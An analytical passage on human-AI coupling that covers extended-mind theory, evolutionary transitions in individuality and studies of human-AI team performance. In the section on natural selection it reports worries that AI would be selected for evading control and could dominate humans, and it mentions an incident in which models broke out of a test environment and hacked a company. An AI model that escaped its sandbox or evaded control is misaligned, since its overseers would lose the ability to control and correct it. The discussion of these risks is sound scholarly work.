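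The model's training had already covered some of Clark's work, so it could answer several of the questions without the database. Smart and colleagues didn't consider this difficulty decisive, because Inga could also use a notebook for an address she remembers. The bigger problem for them was that the app looks up the passages for the model, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. The app starts and finishes every exchange, so the model could just as well be an extension of the app. They conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, although according to a footnote, this is Smart's view and the authors disagree about how much the problem matters. Newer models that start searches themselves don't have this problem.

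The test can also be applied to people. A novelist who opens a chatbot to get past a difficult scene is in Otto's position. A doctor is in Digital Andy's position if a hospital's software picks each scan, sends it to the doctor, collects the answer and files the report. If the doctor and the software form a larger thinking system, the doctor is one of its components, and calling that system an extension of the doctor's mind would be misleading.

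### Systems that explain performance

Researchers who study work often avoid the question of whose mind is doing the thinking. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that extended-mind theory is about when a resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, while distributed cognition is about how people, objects and established practices do cognitive work together.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the second approach in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), from observing navigation aboard a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on both sides of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings by telephone. Another sailor records the bearings, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position, which the team works out together and no member works out alone. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the sailors had to do extra arithmetic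 for each bearing, and after some confusion they settled into an efficient division of labor that nobody had planned. Studying only the plotter's mind would not explain how the team arrived at it.

In *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study safety in complex work, similarly treat people and machines as one system when together they keep some process under control. They draw the system's boundary according to what they want to explain. An analyst might include only the driver and the car to explain why the car braked late, but would add the road and the signals to explain a traffic jam. There is no single correct boundary, and including the car in the system doesn't imply that it has a mind.

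For most practical purposes, it is more useful to think of humans and AI as parts of one system. A hospital that wants to know why its doctors miss more tumors on Friday afternoons should study the doctors, the AI program and the queue of scans together. Adams and Aizawa could agree to that without changing their views.

### Aligning the pair

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea of a joint system to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Under the slogan "AI as Part of Self", they argue that researchers should study the human-AI system as a whole, because constraining the AI as an external object can't achieve alignment. In their view, researchers should design this system for "co-regulation", in which each side constrains the other. People would keep responsibility for goals and values, and the AI would contribute pattern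 recognition and fast inference.

Part of their case rests on "System 0", a proposed stage of thinking before both quick intuition and slow deliberation. A recommendation system, for example, selects what a person sees before the person weighs any options. Someone who carefully evaluates three options may never learn that an AI removed a fourth. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that testing the AI alone would not detect this kind of influence, the loss of skills, or the gradual transfer of authority from the user to the machine. They suggest measuring the coupling by how far people's answers depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions.

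They consider the objection that existing methods, such as choosing the right level of automation and helping people trust it appropriately, already address these problems. They reply that AI agents working through long tasks disrupt human supervision before the person can restore it. But they concede that they developed their claims mainly for conversational AI, and that the claims may not apply to agents. An agent that works overnight while its user sleeps is especially hard to count as part of the user's self. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework or System 0.

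Their recommendation to study the whole system is stronger than their claim about the self. Hutchins studied the navigation team without deciding whether the chart was part of any navigator's self. Studying the human and AI together also doesn't reduce the need to test the model, since a model that deceives its users is dangerous in any partnership.

On a deflationary view, talk of a "merger" only redescribes tool use, and Altman's examples of phones and feeds show that technology strongly influences people, which nobody disputed. Clark and Chalmers deny that the difference is only verbal, because researchers who accept their view will study notebooks and screens with methods once reserved for the brain. But Hutchins could use those methods without accepting their view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats the practical question as an empirical one about what the pair achieves and what happens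 to the person's unaided abilities. The deflationary view seems right about forecasts, since calling the pair a "merger" doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict by measuring coupling. It is less convincing about ethics, because people treat an injury differently from damage to property.

### Responsibility, goals and safety

If an assistant is part of its user, its mistakes start to look like the user's own, much like lapses of memory. A provider facing a lawsuit could use this view to shift blame to the user. But Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a provider that changed the assistant without warning would bear more responsibility. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that the assistant is part of the user. Even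 if the assistant only supports the user's reasoning, disrupting it requires a justification in proportion to what the user loses.

A human and an AI may count as one system when we explain a mistake, but not when we assign blame for it. A missed tumor may result from the program, the doctor and the schedule together, but a court still has to decide what the hospital, the doctor and the software company each owe. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, treats AI as a possible collaborator but insists that humans keep the leading role and the final decision. This makes it easier to say who is in charge, but it is fair to the doctor only if the doctor has enough time and information to decide.

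The maker of Otto's notebook has no interest in what he writes once he has bought it, but the provider of an AI companion may earn more if its users talk longer. If the companion keeps someone up until two in the morning, treating it as part of the user makes the late night look like the user's own choice. It is easier to ask whose goal the conversation served when the companion counts as a second party. So it is safer to assume two sets of goals until someone has shown that they coincide.

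Engineers also need to decide how large a system to test. An accurate model can be unsafe when paired with a doctor who has stopped looking at the scans, so testing the model alone isn't enough, and even testing the pair may not be. In lectures in Lisbon in 2024, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that AI services from different companies could organize themselves into opaque "megasystems" that include many humans as nodes and that ordinary alignment techniques can't handle. A hospital might buy its scan reader from one company and its report writer from another, then send the reports to an insurer that uses a third company's program to approve treatment. Each program could pass its own tests, and an error in the first could still pass through all three.

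## Could human-AI pairs become units of natural selection?

Biologists count several things as one individual if natural selection acts on the whole, whether or not the whole can think. In a transition in individuality, separate entities evolve into parts of a new unit of selection. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, merged into the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. Single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a person and an AI device could go through the same kind of change. The parts of such a unit share a reproductive fate, so neither partner could easily leave.

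Natural selection can act on groups as units only if the groups vary, their differences affect how well they reproduce, and their offspring resemble them. Beehives meet all three requirements. Hives differ, they give rise to new hives, and a new hive resembles the old one because a single queen's line founds it. Human societies also differ and compete, but they rarely leave offspring societies that resemble them. Rainey compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. Tight coupling isn't one of the requirements, and a tightly coupled human-AI pair may never produce another pair like itself.

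Biologists distinguish two kinds of transition. A fraternal transition joins relatives, such as the cells of a body, which all descend from one cell. Since relatives are already alike, the hard part is getting the group to reproduce as a group. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners, such as the archaeon and the bacterium. Each partner can already reproduce, so the hard part is getting them to reproduce together, generation after generation. A transition joining humans and AI would normally be egalitarian. Rainey thinks a fraternal one, which would turn people into something like a beehive with a single reproducing line, is an "infinitely remote possibility". *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Rainey's paper, describes a proposal that humans already went through a transition more than 500,000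 years ago, when closed bands with their own cultures became units of selection.

According to *The first major transition* (2026), a transition partly suppresses selection among the parts but never eliminates it. In cancer, for example, cells multiply at the expense of the body they belong to.

### Reeds and colored bacteria

The start of a transition is hard to explain because natural selection among groups can't begin until the groups already reproduce in some way, though it could then refine how they do so. Rainey proposes ecological scaffolding, in which the environment supplies the properties a group lacks until the group evolves its own.

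Rainey illustrates this with a pond in which bacteria have used up most of the oxygen. There is plenty at the surface, but the bacteria can stay there only if they cling to something, such as a reed. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants grow into a mat. The reeds stand far enough apart to keep the mats separate. When a mat becomes too heavy, it sinks, and a cell from another mat colonizes the empty reed. The mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although no cell has evolved any ability to form a group. Cells that grow fast but sink their mat early will lose out to slower cells that make a glue and keep the mat afloat. If this continues long enough, the mats may evolve their own way of spreading and no longer need the reeds.

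Rainey's paper also reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell that applies the idea to two partners. They put equal mixtures of two bacterial strains into 60 small wells. The strains were identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities to reproduce and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample in a fresh well. They did this 35 times.

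When they chose the 30 communities at random, green cells took over every one, because green cells grow faster. When they chose the 30 yellowest communities, the mixtures stayed yellow. Selection among communities had overcome the green cells' advantage within each community.

This is good evidence that an outside rule can make two partners evolve as a unit, but the experimenters had to keep applying the rule. The red and green cells had not evolved a way to keep their own numbers balanced, though Rainey expects they eventually would. If one community in ten resembled its parent, and a mutation in a red cell raised that to one in two, the mutant's descendants would soon fill the plate. His support for this prediction comes from mathematical models, in which communities continued to resemble their parents after the modelers removed the scaffold.

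### From parent to child

In Rainey's human version, a law replaces the experimenter. It requires everyone to have a personal AI device and, when someone has a child, requires the contents of the parent's device to be copied onto a new one for the child. Children would then inherit both their parents' genes and the algorithms shaped by their parents' habits, so the human and the AI would share a line of descent without anyone putting AI into human eggs or sperm. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions still on them.

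Pairs that raised more children would become more common. At first the device would depend completely on its owner, but the owner could manage without the device. Rainey expects selection to make the dependence mutual, at which point the law would no longer be necessary. He calls such transitions "imminently realizable". That is a fair description of the copying, which is technically trivial. It is much less certain that selection would then make the dependence mutual, since the evidence for that comes from bacteria and models.

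People have also passed down hammers for thousands of years. Rainey concedes that this case is strikingly similar to that of AI devices, and that people and hammers have come to depend on each other too. But he expects dependence between people and AI to develop much faster, because an AI device can learn from a person and prompt an immediate reaction, while a hammer barely responds to its owner.

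He worries more about who would control the copying. A state or a religious group could insert algorithms that steer people toward its own goals, and children would receive them with the rest of what was copied. This danger doesn't depend on the evolutionary argument, because a government that dictated the contents of every child's assistant would have enormous influence within one generation, long before natural selection had any effect.

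### Three routes and a copied firm

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) extends the argument to cases in which the new partner comes from within a lineage instead of joining from outside. His first precedent is a cancer of Tasmanian devils that began as one animal's cells and now passes from host to host as its own lineage. The cancer still harms the devils, but it shows that something a lineage produces can start to evolve separately. In laboratory bacteria, by contrast, mutants that began by exploiting a group have ended up helping it reproduce. Rainey then describes three routes by which AI, as a human product, might become part of a new individual.

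On one route, AI is lasting infrastructure that people live with but has no offspring. Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit this description. Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, much as Lamarck believed animals pass on traits acquired during their lives. Such systems could influence human evolution by affecting which people thrive, but Rainey concludes that this route falls short because the human and the AI would not reproduce as a unit. It would come closer if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

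Another route begins with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve on their own. People could then form partnerships with them, as the archaeon did with the bacterium. These partnerships could meet all three requirements if each AI lineage stayed reliably coupled to its humans. But the AI lineages might develop interests that conflict with their partners', so both sides would need ways to punish or avoid cheats.

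The remaining route is the rule that parents pass their AI to their children. It also meets the requirements, and Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for a transition from within. Ordinary chatbot use doesn't qualify. The novelist and her chatbot may influence each other for years, but her daughter gets the same model as everyone else when she opens an account.

Firms could offer a faster way. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt points out that most firms don't reproduce regularly because training people and transferring a structure take a lot of resources. AI agents could carry much of that structure in a form that is easy to copy. For example, a hospital might open a clinic by copying the agents that schedule patients, sort scans and train staff, and then hire doctors to work with them.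 If that clinic founded others in the same way, the clinics would form a family tree, and market competition could favor some branches over others. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* draws the uncomfortable conclusion that such firms would probably hire, train and keep people based on how well they complied with the AI's routines.

Schönfeldt presents this as a preliminary theoretical analysis, and neither he nor Rainey gives an example of a firm that already reproduces this way. Still, the idea seems the most plausible of the proposals, because a firm could produce a new generation in months. Restaurant franchises already do something similar with a manual. But the clinic would pass on its organization, not its employees, since doctors can resign and their children don't inherit their jobs. The firm would be the new individual, and people would belong to it only through their roles.

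### What Rainey and Hochberg expect

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg brought the idea to a wider audience in September 2025 with an opinion piece in PNAS. In its opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they describe a hypothetical global AI system that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function" and that might arise through economic and other competition as well as by design. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible future in which humans would provide reproduction and energy while the AI served as the informational hub.

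Rainey and Hochberg already see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can access. They also cite the feedback loop that Altman described and people's growing reliance on AI. These are signs of coupling, but none shows that human-AI pairs produce offspring pairs or that some kinds of pair are spreading at the expense of others. By the standard that Rainey set out a year later, a global system that doesn't reproduce would not form a full evolutionary individual with its users. Of the scenarios, the 2025 one is therefore closest to existing AI but furthest from meeting the biological definition.

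Neither author treats the transition as inevitable. They describe their piece as speculative, according to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of their view, the result will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. They want people to steer toward cooperation while preserving human agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). They are less confident about how to do this. Heise online notes that AI is developing so quickly that existing tools may be inadequate. Rainey's 2026 paper sets out how people could recognize a transition but doesn't predict one, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part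 of an individual?* (2026).

The emphasis on governance follows from the theory. If laws and customs are the scaffold, a legislature can repeal them, just as the experimenters could have stopped choosing yellow wells. But the theory also predicts that the partners eventually become unable to do without each other, which makes the scaffold unnecessary, so repeal would have to come before then.

### Ending up like the mitochondrion

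The complex cell formed from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its genes and is controlled by the nucleus. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that humans could likewise become essential but subordinate parts of a human-AI unit. Selection on that unit would favor control by whichever part was better at coordinating reproduction, development and the flow of information, and that might be the AI, even though humans created it.

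Hochberg is less worried, and describes such a transformation as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of organization. But the larger unit can succeed while its parts lose their independence, as happened with the complex cell, whose mitochondria can no longer live outside it.

The comparison shows that the partner that starts a transition can lose control of it. One case can't show how likely that is, but it does suggest watching which partner controls the other's reproduction. According to Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test AI is now the subordinate partner, because people decide which models to copy and which to retire. If people ended up in the mitochondrion's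 position, they would lose the power to decide which AI systems spread, while those systems increasingly determined who met whom and who got hired. AI already has some influence over meeting and hiring through dating apps and hiring software, but so far people have kept most of their control over which systems spread.

### Slow generations and missing inheritance

The bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take roughly a thousand years. AI models change much faster than that. ChatGPT appeared about four years ago, a fraction of one human generation, and the model behind it has already been replaced several times. For selection to act on families and their assistants together, something in the assistant would have to persist through dozens of such replacements and still differ from one family to the next.

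Human-AI pairs can evolve by natural selection only if children inherit some of the differences between pairs. Animal breeders calculate the change in a trait per generation as R = h²S, where S is how far the parents, weighted by their number of children, exceed the population average, and h² is the fraction of that difference their children inherit. As an invented example, suppose that a score measures how well people and their assistants work together, that S is 10 points, and that h² is 0.2. The average score would rise by 2 points per generation, so a rise of 10 points would take well over a century. If a company then gave everyone the same new model and deleted the old settings, the assistant's contribution to h² would fall to zero, even if families still differed greatly in how many children they had.

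No country yet has a rule that would prevent this. Handing down a phone is a weak substitute, because the child can install other apps, copy a friend's settings or switch to another company. Traits that spread sideways like this undermine the process Rainey describes. Boudry and Friederich explain that natural selection works best when individuals inherit their traits from a few parents, and that it weakens as lines of descent become tangled. Their point is about AI systems, whose developers borrow freely from one another, but it applies at least as well to human-AI pairs.

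Solé and colleagues, a group that includes Hochberg, suggest a way around slow generations. They argue that human-AI pairs might become a new unit of selection over long periods because of the ideas that pass through them, not because of births. Their model follows memes, which are phrases, stories or instructions that people and language models copy from each other. If x is a meme's share of everything in circulation and f is how readily it spreads, then

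change in x = x·(f − average f) + gains from mutation − losses to mutation

A meme that spreads more readily than average becomes more common, and memes also mutate into one another. In the model, people forget memes faster than language models do. This kind of evolution can happen within days, and it may well favor memes that are bad for people. But the variable x in the equation counts memes, not human-AI pairs. Even if the model showed that flattering answers spread and harm users, it would not show that a user and a chatbot had become a unit of selection.

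### Designed or bred?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolutionary forces will influence which AIs people copy and which they forget, even though humans oversee the process. He expected selection to favor selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they compare it to dog breeding. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. The traits that selection favors depend on who is selecting, and AI companies and their customers mostly want systems that help.

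This matters most for the route on which AI systems copy themselves, because the partnership needs an AI lineage that reproduces in its own right. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in PNAS in April 2026 that such lineages may soon emerge. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they think comparing AI development to animal breeding is too reassuring, because farmers have bred animals for traits that don't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does. Any imperfect attempt to control the copying would also favor the systems best at evading it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Szathmáry warns of a transition in which evolving AI will "replace or at least dominate humans", so the result might not be a partnership.

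Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that even the most evolution-like methods remain under human direction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite their own code to produce new versions of themselves, but people chose the programming tests used to select which agents reproduce. He adds that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. That comparison is weak, because a chess program only chooses moves, while an agent can write code and use the internet. A reader of his later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, pointed to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident did not start a lineage, which would require copies that vary and go on copying themselves. Boudry is right that this has not happened, but he thinks it eventually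 will, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### One individual, but not one mind

Even if a human-AI pair became a unit of selection, that would not show that it thinks as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that either can occur without the other. Many biological collectives are units of selection but not thinkers, and a person and an AI could think together more closely without becoming a new unit of selection. For example, a family of clinics might evolve for decades without a shared mind, and the novelist and her chatbot might form one thinker but leave no descendants.

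For a pair to count as one cognitive individual, Shi requires more than reliable teamwork. The exchange has to change what the two can jointly remember, use and revise. Shi divides human-AI relations into five levels, which don't have to follow one another:

1. In instrumental use, a person could stop using the AI without having to reorganize any mental habits.
2. In cognitive scaffolding, the AI organizes or retrieves information, but the person keeps control of goals and judgments. This is common today.
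3. In recurrent functional coupling, each side's next step regularly depends on the other's, and the routine lasts. This is emerging.
4. In partial informational integration, shared records make the future of both sides depend on their history together. Some agents may make this possible.
5. In constitutive cognitive integration, the person and the AI jointly maintain memories of events, use them across many kinds of task, and revise them in light of the person's goals and values. Nobody has established that this exists.

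Shi also describes what would count as evidence for the highest level. The person's recollections would have to change the AI's record, the AI's retrieval would have to measurably reorganize what the person later remembered or inferred, and both effects would have to carry over into other tasks. The person would also need to remain able to correct the record. Researchers could look for all of this in a single pair over a few years, without needing to observe reproduction.

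## The economic case for tighter coupling

Families and their assistants would need centuries to evolve together, but a business can copy a competitor's way of working within a year. The economic case for tighter coupling relies on this faster process and has three premises:

1. Tightly coupled human-AI systems outperform loosely coupled ones.
2. Competition rewards performance.
3. People and firms that hold back lose ground.

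If all three are true, tight coupling will spread whether or not people like it. For example, a clinic whose program drafts each report while the doctor looks at the scan might charge less than a clinic across town, which would then have to buy the same program or lose patients. Whether the second clinic could survive without the program is a separate question from whether tight coupling works better and whether the market rewards it. Most of the evidence on performance and rewards compares people who have AI with people who don't, but testing the argument requires comparing tighter and looser ways of using it.

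### Why working closely might pay

In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude waiting for a person. At that ratio, even an infinitely fast agent would shorten a session by only 20 percent, while halving the wait would shorten it by 40 percent. The company could halve the wait by having people watch constantly and answer at once, or it could do so without closer coupling by letting agents ask fewer questions.

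Users also have to explain less to an AI that remembers them. The essay *Tight Coupling*, which argues that human-AI hybrids will be the first new form of intelligence, predicts that the AI will build a model of how its partner thinks and that the two will develop a shared "dialect". A scan-reading program might remember that one doctor always wants to see last year's image next to the new one, and that the hospital's older scanner leaves a smudge in one corner.

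Some knowledge never gets written down. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 users for the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. Respondents most often said that AI would never be able to do work that takes judgment and awareness of context. A worker who can't put this knowledge into a prompt has to supply it as the need arises, which favors frequent exchange with the AI. But the survey recorded workers' opinions of their own importance and didn't measure how much their knowledge improves the results.

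A person can also sign a contract, hold a medical license and answer for a mistake in court. *Tight Coupling* lists this legal standing as a human contribution to the partnership. It is a good reason to keep a person in the system but a weak reason for tight coupling, because a doctor can sign a program's work hours after the program finishes it.

*Tight Coupling* also relies on the older claim that AI loses track of long tasks and needs a human to keep its goals steady. That claim has weakened now that agents can complete some day-long tasks without frequent reminders of the goal.

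Agents still fail at most complete jobs, though. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt freelance projects, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the results. Human Progress reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent of the projects, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent when the benchmark came out. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI sometimes hand in research work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. Such failures call for a reviewer who can judge the result. Reviewing is a different job from keeping the agent on course, and it can often be done after the agent has stopped.

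### Memory and lock-in

Sellers also benefit from assistants that remember, because memory can create lock-in, where leaving a system is so difficult that users stay even when they would prefer another. A rival product is less useful on the first day because it lacks the memory that saves the user from repeating things.

Suppose the novelist's assistant saves her 10 hours a month and a rival would save her 12. If she needs 20 hours to teach the rival about her characters, her style and the suggestions she always rejects, she won't break even for ten months. If she expects a still better product within the year, she may never switch. Her current provider can therefore fall somewhat behind, or raise its price somewhat, and still keep her as a customer. Users are locked in to the extent that they have adapted, in Zhao's sense, to one particular AI.

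There is better evidence that people depend on AI in general than that they depend on one seller. In late 2025, METR (2026) offered programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing if they did a random half of them without AI. Many declined, though probably partly because the pay was a third of what METR had offered in an earlier study. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. But a programmer who refuses to work without AI may be willing to switch to another company's agent.

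What people learn by using an assistant could also discourage them from switching to another. Anthropic's data from February 2026 showed that people got better results the longer they had used Claude, according to The Decoder. If they switched, they could still use a general skill such as describing a task clearly, but they would lose the benefit of anything they had learned about Claude's particular habits.

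Sellers don't always profit from closer exchange, however. Many charge by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. Anthropic found that the kinds of output for which users delegated more decisions also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. A company that charges by the token earns more from an agent that works all night than from a short conversation. Under a flat monthly fee, the extra tokens cost the seller money, and it gains mainly when the customer renews. Memory helps the seller under either kind of pricing, but constant back-and-forth may not.

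### What the experiments found

The best-known test of human-AI teams predates most use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured a human alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as classifying images and writing text, they converted each result to Hedges' g:

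g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

A small correction then adjusts for experiments with few participants. A g of 0.5 means the pair did better by half a standard deviation.

On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone (g = 0.64). But the pair did worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

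The loss came from decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (average g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the average was +0.19. That gain could have been chance, since there were only 34 results for creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, the person can often supply the idea and the machine can do the routine filling in.

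Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When the human was better alone, the pair outperformed both partners (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One research team had used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

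*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' 2024 analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but again did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models. Newer models won't necessarily close the gap, because pairs in the 2024 analysis fell short specifically when the AI was the stronger partner, and better models will be the stronger partner more often.

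Pairs in the 2026 analysis did better, compared with the better partner working alone, when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up, since the experiments differed in many other ways. If the finding holds up, it would weaken the economic case for tighter coupling. A doctor and a program that both study every scan and agree on an answer are more tightly coupled than a pair in which the program measures the shadows and the doctor makes the diagnosis, but the second pair may do better.

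Tong draws the opposite lesson from the poor results on decisions, arguing that lasting gains come when AI works as an internalized part of its user's thinking. Most experiments would miss a benefit that takes months to develop, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't cover long-term effects. So Tong may be right, but the argument needs evidence from human-AI pairs that have worked together for a long time.

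### Medicine, software and consulting

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians using language models with clinicians working alone. In two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment decisions together, clinicians with AI did about five percentage points better, but the results varied so much that a similar study could plausibly find anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Three studies measured time and found no saving on average. Written documentation improved, but factual error rates remained around 26 to 36 percent. Adding a clinician did not always improve results in studies that also tested the model alone.

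In software, the results have changed within two years. In early 2025, experienced programmers in a METR study took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20 percent faster (Dubach, 2026). METR's later experiment, which many programmers declined to join, covered 57 people and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first study now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 percent less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

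A newer METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this difficulty by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A better model can therefore save people a lot of time while they stay involved in the work.

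*Harnessing Abundance* (2026) reports the results of the standard experiment in consulting, a 2023 study that assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, those with GPT-4 worked 25.1 percent faster, and the quality of their work was over 40 percent higher. On a task chosen to lie outside those abilities, they were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer. Their ideas were also more alike.

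In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. The assistant helped everybody, and less educated people most, but education still affected how well people performed without it. A firm could thus get work of more even quality from its staff for as long as it kept paying for the AI.

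All of these studies varied whether people had AI or which model they had, but not how tightly the people and the AI were coupled. They therefore support using AI much more strongly than they support tight coupling.

### How people divide the work now

Usage data show what people choose when no experimenter is involved. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document", or only sends back corrections. It counts more collaborative conversations as augmentation. In an early analysis of more than four million conversations, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues found 43 percent automation and 57 percent augmentation, according to a catalog entry for Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026). By September 2025, automation had reached about 50 percent on the Claude website. Anthropic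 reported that it was 77 percent among businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software.

Since then, much of the growth has been in agents. The June 2026 report compares chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. When people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code users left more decisions to the AI, and about two-thirds of that difference came from delegating more on the same tasks.

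The difference persisted among people using the same model, so programmers' tendency to use more capable models doesn't fully explain it. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This supports the view that designers decide how tight coupling becomes, although people who want to delegate may also choose the product that makes it easy.

People stay more involved in well-paid work, and Claude also does more. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in the worst-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, offered a possible reason in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026): Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable there.

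Delegation has grown faster inside Anthropic. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. Other companies may not increase delegation as quickly, since few have employees who build the agents they use.

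If this is what the most enthusiastic users choose, the trend is toward arrangements like the coding agent with automatic approval more than toward closer exchange between people and AI. Such an agent is tightly coupled only in Perrow's sense, meaning there is little slack between one step and the next.

### Workers, firms and vendors

AI can speed up individual workers much more than it speeds up their firm. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a company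 faster by the same amount. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Part of the gap is arithmetic. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

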